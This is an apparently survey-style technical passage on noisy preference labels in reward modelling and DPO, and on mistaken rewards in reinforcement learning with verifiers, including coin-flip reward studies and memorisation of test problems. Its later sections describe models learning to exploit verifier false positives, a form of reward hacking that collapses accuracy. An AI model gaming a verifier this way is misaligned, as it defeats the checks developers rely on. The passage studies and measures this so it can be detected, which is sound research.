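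The third source is real differences in values or taste, which are not errors at all.

### What uniform flips do to the margins

Uniform flips are symmetric noise with two classes, so they pull every preference towards 50%. If 90% of people prefer response A to response B and 20% of the recorded choices flip, only 74% of the records favour A. For any flip rate e, the rule is

recorded share = e + (1 − 2e) × true share

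As long as e is below 50%, the majority's choice stays the same. At 50% the records contain no information, and above 50% they point the wrong way. The margins shrink, however, and large ones shrink the most:

| True share | True margin | Share after 20% flips | Margin after 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Even a unanimous preference would have a margin of only ln 4, or about 1.39. A reward model that learns these shares can still score a dangerous answer below a good one, but it scores the dangerous answer only slightly below a clumsy one. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant cannot fix this, because the margins have not all shrunk by the same factor.

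The flipped data also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If A beats B by a margin of 2.2 and B beats C by the same margin, A should beat C by 4.4. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces the first two margins to 1.05 each, but it reduces the third to 1.34 instead of 2.1. No set of three rewards can match all three margins, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

### Smoothed and unbiased losses

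Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of adjusting the loss for flips. Mitchell had proposed the first in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It is label smoothing applied to comparisons:

smoothed loss = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

The derivative with respect to the margin is σ(m) − (1 − e). It is zero when σ(m) = 1 − e, so the best margin is

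m = ln((1 − e)/e)

Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 limits the reward margin between two responses to ln 9, or about 2.2. The ordinary loss has no such limit, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty about every recorded choice, including the flipped ones. Smoothing prevents that, but it also shrinks margins that label noise has already reduced. At a rate of 0.2, it lowers a recorded preference share of 0.74 to a training target of 0.64.

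The second method, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. Writing L(m) for −log σ(m),

unbiased loss = [(1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

This is backward correction applied to comparisons. At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are again 1.33 on the recorded choice and −0.33 on its opposite. Averaged over the flips, the loss equals the loss on clean data.

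Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the resulting model's error shrinks with more data at the usual rate, apart from an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. Offsetting that factor takes about 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. The proof assumes a simple form of model, starting responses that cover the possibilities well, and a known flip rate that is the same for every pair. In practice, the researchers choose the flip rate by cross-validation.

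Backward correction has the same weakness in reward models as in classifiers. Most datasets contain each comparison only once, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin widens, so a large model can become extremely confident about the flipped pairs too.

### Predicting the recorded choice

A third loss uses forward correction, which adjusts the model's prediction for the expected flips:

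−log[(1 − e) σ(m) + e σ(−m)]

If 74% of records favour A and the flip rate is 20%, this loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.9, the true share favouring A. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss but preferred their own because, although this loss has the correct minimum, its average differs from the clean loss.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at a loss that looks new:

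−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], with a = e/(1 − e)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − e turns it into the expression in the third loss, so the two losses differ only by a constant and train a model identically. Wang and colleagues add an analysis of why the loss works, versions for both reward models and DPO, and experiments.

The losses differ most on pairs where the model disagrees with the record. These figures show how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, at an assumed flip rate of 20%:

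| Loss | Margin of −4 | Margin of 0 | Margin of +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Unbiased | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Third loss | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −4, the model assigns a 98% probability to the recorded preference being wrong. The first three losses give the most weight to these pairs, which are the most likely to have flipped labels. The third loss gives them almost no weight and concentrates on pairs that the model scores similarly. The risk is that if the model learns something wrong early in training, this loss will also give little weight to the correct labels that could have fixed the error.

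Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with this loss if every true preference is certain. That would be useful because developers rarely know the true rate, but the result can fail when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer A, no labels are flipped, and a developer assumes a flip rate of 40%, the highest share the loss can fit is 60%. It therefore pushes the margin up without limit, and the model treats a 70% majority as unanimous.

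### Flips that depend on the pair

Uniform corrections fail when some pairs are much more error-prone than others. Imagine that a third of the pairs set a good short answer against a long, polished but wrong one, and that annotators flip 60% of their choices on these pairs and none on the rest. The average flip rate is 20%. If 90% of people would prefer the short answer on reflection, its recorded share is

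0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

Correcting a recorded share of 0.42 for a 20% flip rate gives (0.42 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.37, which is further from the true share. On the pairs without flips, the same correction turns a recorded share of 0.9 into 1.17, an impossible probability, so the model becomes certain. Smoothing doesn't help either, because it pulls every share towards 0.5 but never across it.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore use the third loss with a separate flip rate for each pair. A small model estimates this rate from how long the responses are, how predictable their wording is, and how much reward the language model implicitly gives them. After a warm-up for the small model, the researchers train it and the language model in turns. When the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the loss reverses direction and trains the language model to prefer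 the response the annotator rejected.

True preferences cannot be separated from flips using the recorded share alone. A recorded share of 0.42 might come from a true share of 0.9 with 60% of labels flipped, or from a true share of 0.42 with no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly, but only if the language model already predicts true preferences accurately. Their length measures also ignore which response is longer, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable for pairs with very different lengths, but not that annotators favour the longer answer. In the example above, it could wrongly reverse choices in which the longer answer was better.

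A developer who cannot tell which explanation of the data is right can try to be cautious about all of them. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a language model to match the reward differences given by a reward model. This requires a reliable reward model, which is hard to extract from noisy preferences, so the paper adds a pessimistic version to allow for the uncertainty.

### Experiments with added flips

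Wang and colleagues tested the losses on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the preferences and trained both reward models and DPO models. To test a reward model, they had a fine-tuned language model write 20 responses to each prompt and let the reward model choose one. GPT-5 then compared that choice with the language model's default response. The DPO models wrote their own responses, which GPT-5 compared with those of the fine-tuned model they started from. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B at the three flip rates:

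| Method and loss | Dialogue: 0%, 20%, 40% | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 |
| Reward model, smoothed | 80.7, 76.1, 70.1 | 80.8, 76.5, 69.9 |
| Reward model, unbiased | 79.9, 78.3, 72.4 | 77.3, 77.7, 68.6 |
| Reward model, third loss | 81.4, 78.9, 72.6 | 82.8, 83.2, 77.5 |
| DPO, ordinary | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
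| DPO, smoothed | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| DPO, unbiased | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| DPO, third loss | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

Ordinary training worked fairly well with 20% of the preference labels flipped, but much less well with 40%. Smoothing made little difference, while the unbiased loss and the third loss helped DPO a great deal. A few win rates rose slightly with 20% of labels flipped, but none of these increases appeared on both datasets, so they are weak evidence that flipping labels helps.

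The original datasets already contain errors, so the 0% columns don't represent clean data. If 25% of the original preferences were already flipped, flipping another 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. That would leave very little signal and might explain the steep drop at the end.

Wang and colleagues also trained larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, without adding flips. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B won 65.4% of comparisons after ordinary training, 63.1% with smoothing, 72.1% with the unbiased loss and 74.3% with the third loss. Smoothing did slightly worse than ordinary training in all four tests on this dataset. The gains from the other losses may come from correcting real errors, but a loss that limits confidence or changes the size of the training steps could also help on clean data.

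Xu and colleagues tested flips that depend on the pair. They generated a random rule based on features of the responses and flipped the pairs to which it gave the highest scores. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often its implicit rewards favoured the better response in clean test pairs. Another model judged its responses against those of the starting model. The figures are percentages at flip rates of 10% and 40%:

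| DPO loss | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.8 → 51.9 | 60.1 → 64.4 | 93.5 → 58.6 | 34.1 → 26.9 |
| Smoothed | 62.6 → 53.9 | 67.8 → 67.1 | 93.2 → 60.9 | 57.0 → 49.1 |
| Unbiased | 65.9 → 47.7 | 56.7 → 57.8 | 96.7 → 56.8 | 82.8 → 54.1 |
| Flipping-aware | 67.2 → 70.8 | 68.5 → 69.8 | 99.2 → 98.8 | 88.9 → 78.6 |

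When 40% of the preference labels in UltraFeedback were flipped, the unbiased loss did worse than guessing, while the flipping-aware loss stayed accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, the flipping-aware loss reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

The test favours the method, though, because the rule that created the flips had the same mathematical form as the model that estimated them. The rule also flipped every pair above a threshold, which made the errors unusually regular. The researchers did make the task somewhat harder by giving the estimating model only the length features. Without added flips, the method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate at about 67%.

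The damage from flipped labels varies widely across these experiments. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more flips can lower the win rate by 30%. In their own experiment, 10% pair-dependent flips cut ordinary DPO's win rate on HH_Golden from 87.0% to 34.1%, whereas 20% random flips lowered DPO's win rate by only five points on Wang and colleagues' dialogue data. The flip rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which pairs are mislabeled.

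### A different kind of reward model

Duan and colleagues changed the structure of the reward model instead of the loss. Their Bayesian model calculates the reward as a sum of many non-negative factors. Training pushes most factors toward zero and treats their values as uncertain, which should make it harder for the model to rely on accidental patterns.

In one experiment, Gemma-2B reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise. On new comparisons from the same source, the noise reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 68.8% to 66.0% and a Bayesian model's from 74.2% to 71.8%. The Bayesian model was clearly more accurate, but it lost almost as much accuracy to the noise. Its advantage was larger at higher noise rates. With 40% noise, it performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% noise.

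On RewardBench, which tests reward models on other kinds of comparison, the noise had no consistent effect, which is a reason to be cautious about any single improvement. With noise, the average score of a label-smoothed model rose from 61.1% to 65.8% when built on Gemma-2B but fell from 76.6% to 74.7% when built on the newer Gemma-2-2B. The Bayesian model's score fell from 72.5% to 67.6% with Gemma-2B and rose from 79.7% to 80.6% with Gemma-2-2B.

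The Bayesian model also cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on the comparisons with long, well-formatted wrong answers. But its accuracy there rose by only 2.7 percentage points, and it still scored the wrong answer higher most of the time, so a low correlation with length does not show that a reward model has learned to judge content.

### When corrupted comparisons helped

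*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from corrupted preference labels. Its method uses second-order labels, which record which of two preferences is stronger. If people prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer C to D, training pushes the margin between A and B above the current margin between C and D. The model trains only on the stronger preference, and the weaker one supplies the threshold.

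Two variants of the method build the second-order labels from UltraFeedback's scores. The iterative variant compares every preference with two weaker ones, so that weak preferences get as much training as strong ones. The random variant pairs preferences at random, which gives strong ones more training. On Llama-3.2-3B, the iterative variant predicted 80.0% of test preferences correctly, compared with 71.2% for ordinary DPO.

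They then flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the second-order labels at random. The iterative variant's accuracy rose slightly, but both variants wrote worse responses, as judged by another reward model. In a second test, labels were more likely to be flipped when the two preferences were similar in strength, and a higher temperature setting meant more flips. If the strengths differ by 2, about 12% of labels flip at a temperature of 1 and 47% at 16. As the temperature rose from 1 to 16, the iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, and its win rate stayed at 56%.

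Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as regularisation. In their view, the iterative variant overfits to its many comparisons among weak preferences, and noise in those comparisons reduces the overfitting. They add that the variant's high accuracy may come mainly from how it samples preferences rather than from the second-order labels, since accuracy rose even when half the labels were wrong.

This exception is narrow because the underlying preferences stayed the same. A corrupted label only changed which of two comparisons trained the model and which set the threshold. It never taught the model to prefer a worse response. The two tests also gave conflicting results for the random variant, whose win rate fell with uniform flips but rose from 56% to 59% in the second test. The result does not support leaving ordinary preference flips in a dataset.

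### Whether a less accurate reward model can train a better model

Flipped preference labels could still help indirectly if a reward model can be too accurate. In question-answering experiments with small models, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, but learning also depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a language model chooses between two responses, writing the first with probability p. Raising the logit of the first response changes the average reward at a rate of

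p(1 − p)(r_1 − r_2)

Razin and colleagues prove that if rewards vary little across the responses a language model writes, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. For example, a reward model that scores a better response 0.51 and a worse one 0.50 ranks them correctly, but training with it is a hundred times slower than with one that scores them 1 and 0. A less accurate reward model whose rewards vary more can therefore produce better results when training time is limited. The best reward model also depends on the language model, because different language models write different responses.

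Flipped labels are still not useful. Uniform flips shrink the margins, which reduces the variation in rewards, and they also make the ranking harder to learn. A developer who wants larger differences can rescale the rewards or collect comparisons among responses the language model tends to write.

Newer results confirm that accuracy alone is a poor guide. In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment, the iterative variant was about nine points more accurate than the random one but had a lower win rate against ordinary DPO (57.8% versus 62.4%). They suggest that the iterative variant gets weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, which matter more for response quality. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, smoothed DPO lost almost nine points of accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%, but its win rate hardly changed. On HH_Golden with 10% of labels flipped,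 ordinary DPO was 93.5% accurate, yet its responses lost about two-thirds of their comparisons. These are DPO models, whose rewards are only implicit, so they don't test Razin and colleagues' theory directly.

### Minority views

All of these corrections assume one true preference behind the records. Suppose 70% of users want short answers and 30% want detailed ones, and every annotator reports their own view correctly. A developer who treats the disagreement as a 30% flip rate will calculate that the true share who want short answers is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1, which removes a real minority from the data.

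Leaving the data unchanged doesn't protect the minority either. If 70% of comparisons favor a short answer over a detailed one, the reward margin between them is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.1, the formula behind DPO multiplies the odds of the short answer by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. The trained model will almost always write the short answer, even for users who want detail. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the 70% share more precise.

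In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of beating another. The rule ignores how much people care, so an answer that six people in ten slightly prefer still wins most comparisons with the alternative, even if it seriously harms the other four.

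A reward model can estimate a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide range signals that people may disagree about the response, and a developer can then avoid responses that some people would rate very badly. Applying this method to data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness made the resulting model less vulnerable to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The method reveals a conflict, but someone still has to decide whose preference should count, or let users choose.

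### What to measure in preference data

Developers of preference datasets can estimate how often annotators slip by showing them some pairs again after a delay. If annotators repeat their own choice 90% of the time, and slips are independent, the slip rate is about 5%. Two annotators with the same views would then agree on 90% of pairs. If they agree on only 73%, most of the disagreement comes from differences in bias, understanding or values, and correcting for a uniform flip rate is the wrong remedy.

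Biases that annotators share need a different test, because annotators can agree and still be biased. The builder can present the same content at two lengths or in two formats, swap the order of the responses, and have experts check a sample. The builder should also break down the error rate by type of pair, since the average can be low even when annotators are wrong more than half the time on one type. Those pairs need new labels or clearer instructions.

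Researchers who want to study differences in values need a dataset that keeps every annotator's choice, with an anonymous identifier, the instructions the annotator followed and, ideally, the strength of the preference. A majority vote discards this information. If the same people are consistently in the minority on one kind of question, developers should treat their choices as information about users, not as errors.

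Finally, the builder should train on the data and have people compare the resulting responses, since a reward model's accuracy can overstate or understate how good those responses will be. Training a second model with an extra 10% of labels flipped, mostly on the pairs annotators find hardest, would show how much more errors of that kind would harm the responses. If the responses get noticeably worse, better labels are probably worth paying for.

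## Reinforcement learning with mistaken rewards

For many maths and programming tasks, a program called a verifier can check the answer, so developers can train a language model without a reward model learned from preferences. The verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Verifiers make mistakes too, but in 2025, researchers reported that a model's maths score rose by 21 points even when they assigned its rewards at random.

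### Comparing responses within a group

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight responses pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two that passed each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the passing responses more likely and those of the other six less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

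A false positive is a wrong response that passes the checker, and a false negative is a correct response that fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Some checkers reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", some tests miss bugs, and some answer keys are wrong. On the competition problems of MATH-500, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct responses but passed no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker failed 16.2% of correct responses and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

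### How errors scale the signal

If errors strike at random, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A verifier that passes 10% of wrong responses and fails 30% of correct ones gives them average rewards of 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, so J is 0.6. For the two verifiers above, J is about 0.90 and 0.50.

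Subtracting the group mean leaves only this difference. If a share c of the responses is correct, the mean reward is the false-positive rate plus J × c. After subtraction, the average is

- J × (1 − c) for a correct response
- −J × c for a wrong response

With a perfect verifier, the same averages are 1 − c and −c, so errors multiply the whole signal by J. When both kinds of error have the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which label flips shrink a learned probability.

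Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result somewhat. When half the responses are correct, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is 2 with a perfect verifier and 1.22 with the verifier in the example. When 90% are correct, the gaps are 3.33 and 1.25. The same error rates therefore reduce the gap more as the model gets better.

Under this theory, random errors can never widen the gap, so they cannot help. The ratio of the gap with noisy rewards to the gap with perfect rewards equals the correlation between the verifier's rewards and the true ones, which cannot exceed 1.

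### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where such training leads. In their simplest case, the model chooses between a good and a bad solution to a problem, and p is the probability of the bad one. With learning rate η and reward standard deviation σ,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The sign of J determines the direction:

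- If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the model learns.
- If J is zero, p drifts with no direction.
- If J is negative, for example because both error rates are 60%, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

In the theory, when J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not its final performance. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The delay can be much longer near the end of training. With a perfect verifier, ten times as many steps cut the remaining error about a hundredfold, but if the verifier rejects any correct responses, they cut it only about tenfold. Under the formula, learning also cannot start if the model never finds a correct solution, because p is then 1 and does not change.

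Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs while adding random errors to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The score also depended on the type of error. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model scored 20.8 without errors, but at a J of 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

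The prediction that the end point stays the same also assumes unlimited training without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi note that, with the penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J. So more training steps may never close the gap.

### Coin flips as rewards

A coin-flip reward passes half of all responses, right or wrong, so J is zero and the model should not improve. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that one model did. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training:

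| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The effect depended on both the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data was collected, the four substitutes for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it clearly more.

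Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 61% of those were right, compared with 28% of those without code. Training with any of the substitute rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

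They suggested that coin-flip rewards strengthen such habits through clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once a token passes the upper limit, rewards that would raise its probability further have no effect, but those that would lower it still do, so random rewards tend to bring it back down. A token that starts at 50% reaches the upper limit at 60%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already does most of the time.

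Without clipping, the gain no longer appeared reliably, though results varied a lot between runs. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping and warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

A month after the first version appeared, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data had included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

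Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. The sign of J predicts this pattern. However, these long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other, so the experiment cannot prove that memorisation caused the whole effect on MATH-500.

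Part of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. The researchers had tested the model before training with a chat format it had never learned, and it scored much higher without that format. Training largely brought the model up to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

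### Clipping, entropy and stronger models

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. With coin-flip rewards, the model often improved when clipping was off and sometimes declined when it was on, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had seen.

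Chen and colleagues argue that clipping instead lowers entropy, a measure of how varied a model's responses are. Lower entropy helps if the model's most common answers are mostly right and hurts if they are mostly wrong. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Entropy alone does not explain the gains either, because accuracy also rose in runs where entropy increased.

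Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of coin-flip rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also have been trained on the test problems, gained much less. They conclude that a model's strength matters more than memorisation. But they acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so its gain does not rule out memorisation.

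Their theory of why strong models benefit is less convincing. It measures how much reward above the group average the correct responses lose when coin flips replace a perfect verifier. If n of G responses are correct, the average loss is

n × (G − n) / G

In a group of 16 responses, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so stronger models lose less. The same expression also gives the total that correct responses would have received from a perfect verifier, so coin-flip rewards remove the whole signal, on average, for both strong and weak models. The smaller loss may explain why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

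Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text, including the questions. It became better at producing the answers but worse at modelling the problems. In a Llama model, both perplexities rose. Adjusting selected neurons in Qwen's middle layers could strengthen or weaken the gain on test problems that the model had probably memorised.

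LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, with gains on the same questions whether rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think this may come from better formatting. However, they counted every question that went from wrong to right as memorised, which assumes part of their conclusion.

These explanations overlap. Random rewards contain no information about which answer is correct, so they can only strengthen or weaken what a model already does. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those behaviors may include recalling answers, reasoning in code and putting the answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi consider the exact mechanism unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

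### Wrong answers that were right

The gain from training on wrong answers needs a separate explanation, because a wrong answer key contains information. The entries in Shao and colleagues' key were answers from the model that had been marked wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases, the software had not recognised that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

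They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers reviewed samples by hand and improved the instructions until a final sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 3%. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong.

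Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems and compared it with models trained on correct answers, on random answers, or with a reward for any answer in a box. Training on the wrong answers gave scores 9.0 points lower than training on correct ones on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than rewarding any answer in a box. Training on random answers lowered the model's scores by 7 to 28 points.

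Smaller shares of wrong answers also did harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, compared with 9.8 when all were. Five variants of GRPO, including one designed to correct for errors and given the true error rate, did not consistently beat the standard method when half the answers were wrong.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model rewarded for wrong answers scored within 5 points of the one rewarded for correct answers and 10 points above the one rewarded for using the box. The hidden correct answers probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, though other differences in the training runs may also have contributed.

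Even the cleaned set of wrong answers did not make the model collapse, although J was negative because correct responses always failed and some wrong ones passed. The theory considers each problem separately, but a real model carries habits from one problem to the next. For example, rewarding a wrong number in a box still teaches the model to put its answer in a box. After training, the model scored higher than before with one attempt at each problem but up to 6.1 points lower with several, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

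### Errors in a real dataset

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used mistakes that people had made by accident. In Text2SQL tasks, a model turns a question such as "Which customers ordered twice in May?" into a database query. The verifier runs the model's query and the one in the answer key and compares the results. The researchers randomly sampled 600 training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset of such questions. One proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 372 items, or 62%.

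They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both versions of the 600 items. The test set also contained errors, so they used a version in which the company Arcwise had already corrected 161 of the 498 items. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected items than after training on the originals. The method designed to correct for errors did not reliably recover the loss.

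This is stronger evidence about natural errors than most noise experiments provide, because both versions contain the same items, the errors are real, and the test answers are clean. The main limit is BIRD's unusually high error rate, which makes the size of the gain a poor guide to what would happen with a dataset in which 5% of items are wrong.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Other studies have found that models can cope with many mistaken rewards. Lv and colleagues, one of the teams in Gupta and Joshi's review, reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. This is impressive, given that J was only 0.2. But the model scored just 4.8% before training, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model under different test conditions. Much of the rise therefore probably came from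 answering in the expected form.

Tolerance of mistaken rewards also varies between models and training set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In El Mansouri and colleagues' study, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Their runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

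Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to produce a feature that causes false positives. For example, a verifier might make no errors except that it passes every response with a certain feature. If 2% of wrong responses have this feature at first, J starts at 0.98, which is nearly perfect. But responses with the feature always earn a reward, so training makes them more common. Once every response has it, every wrong response passes, so J is zero and correct responses no longer earn more reward than wrong ones.

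Egashira and colleagues built false positives of this kind into arithmetic tasks. Without them, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. One exploitable error reduced this to 0.6%, and another made accuracy level off at 64.3%. A third did not cause this kind of harm because the verifier passed responses with that feature only half the time, so the model gained too little from producing it. Verifiers with naturally occurring errors can fail in the same way. When Li, Wu and Liu used a language model as the judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed.

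Some systematic false positives are not exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a model on programming tasks whose tests passed some faulty programs. These tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

False negatives are usually less harmful than false positives because they withhold rewards from good responses instead of rewarding bad ones, but they still hinder training. TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck responses that a rule-based checker rejects, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take about 6% longer.

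These distinctions explain much of the conflict. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random but left most of them correct. Zhu and Kang's answer key consisted of mistakes that the model was already inclined to make, so training reinforced them. Their model earned on average 149% more reward for wrong answers than another model earned for correct ones, because it could easily produce its own old mistakes. As with image labels and worked solutions, scattered errors do less damage than errors that share a pattern.

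A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Developers need to measure both kinds of error throughout training by checking a sample of the model's own responses with a more reliable method. If the verifier's rewards keep rising while scores from the more reliable check stay flat or fall, the model has probably learned to exploit an error in the verifier.

### Tolerance or benefit

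Whether mistaken rewards help depends on what they are compared with. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points over no training, but a one-line prompt alone raised it by 15, and correct rewards raised it by 29. None of these experiments shows mistaken rewards outperforming correct ones for the same model and task. The results are evidence that training can tolerate mistaken rewards, or that almost any training could bring out abilities the model already has.

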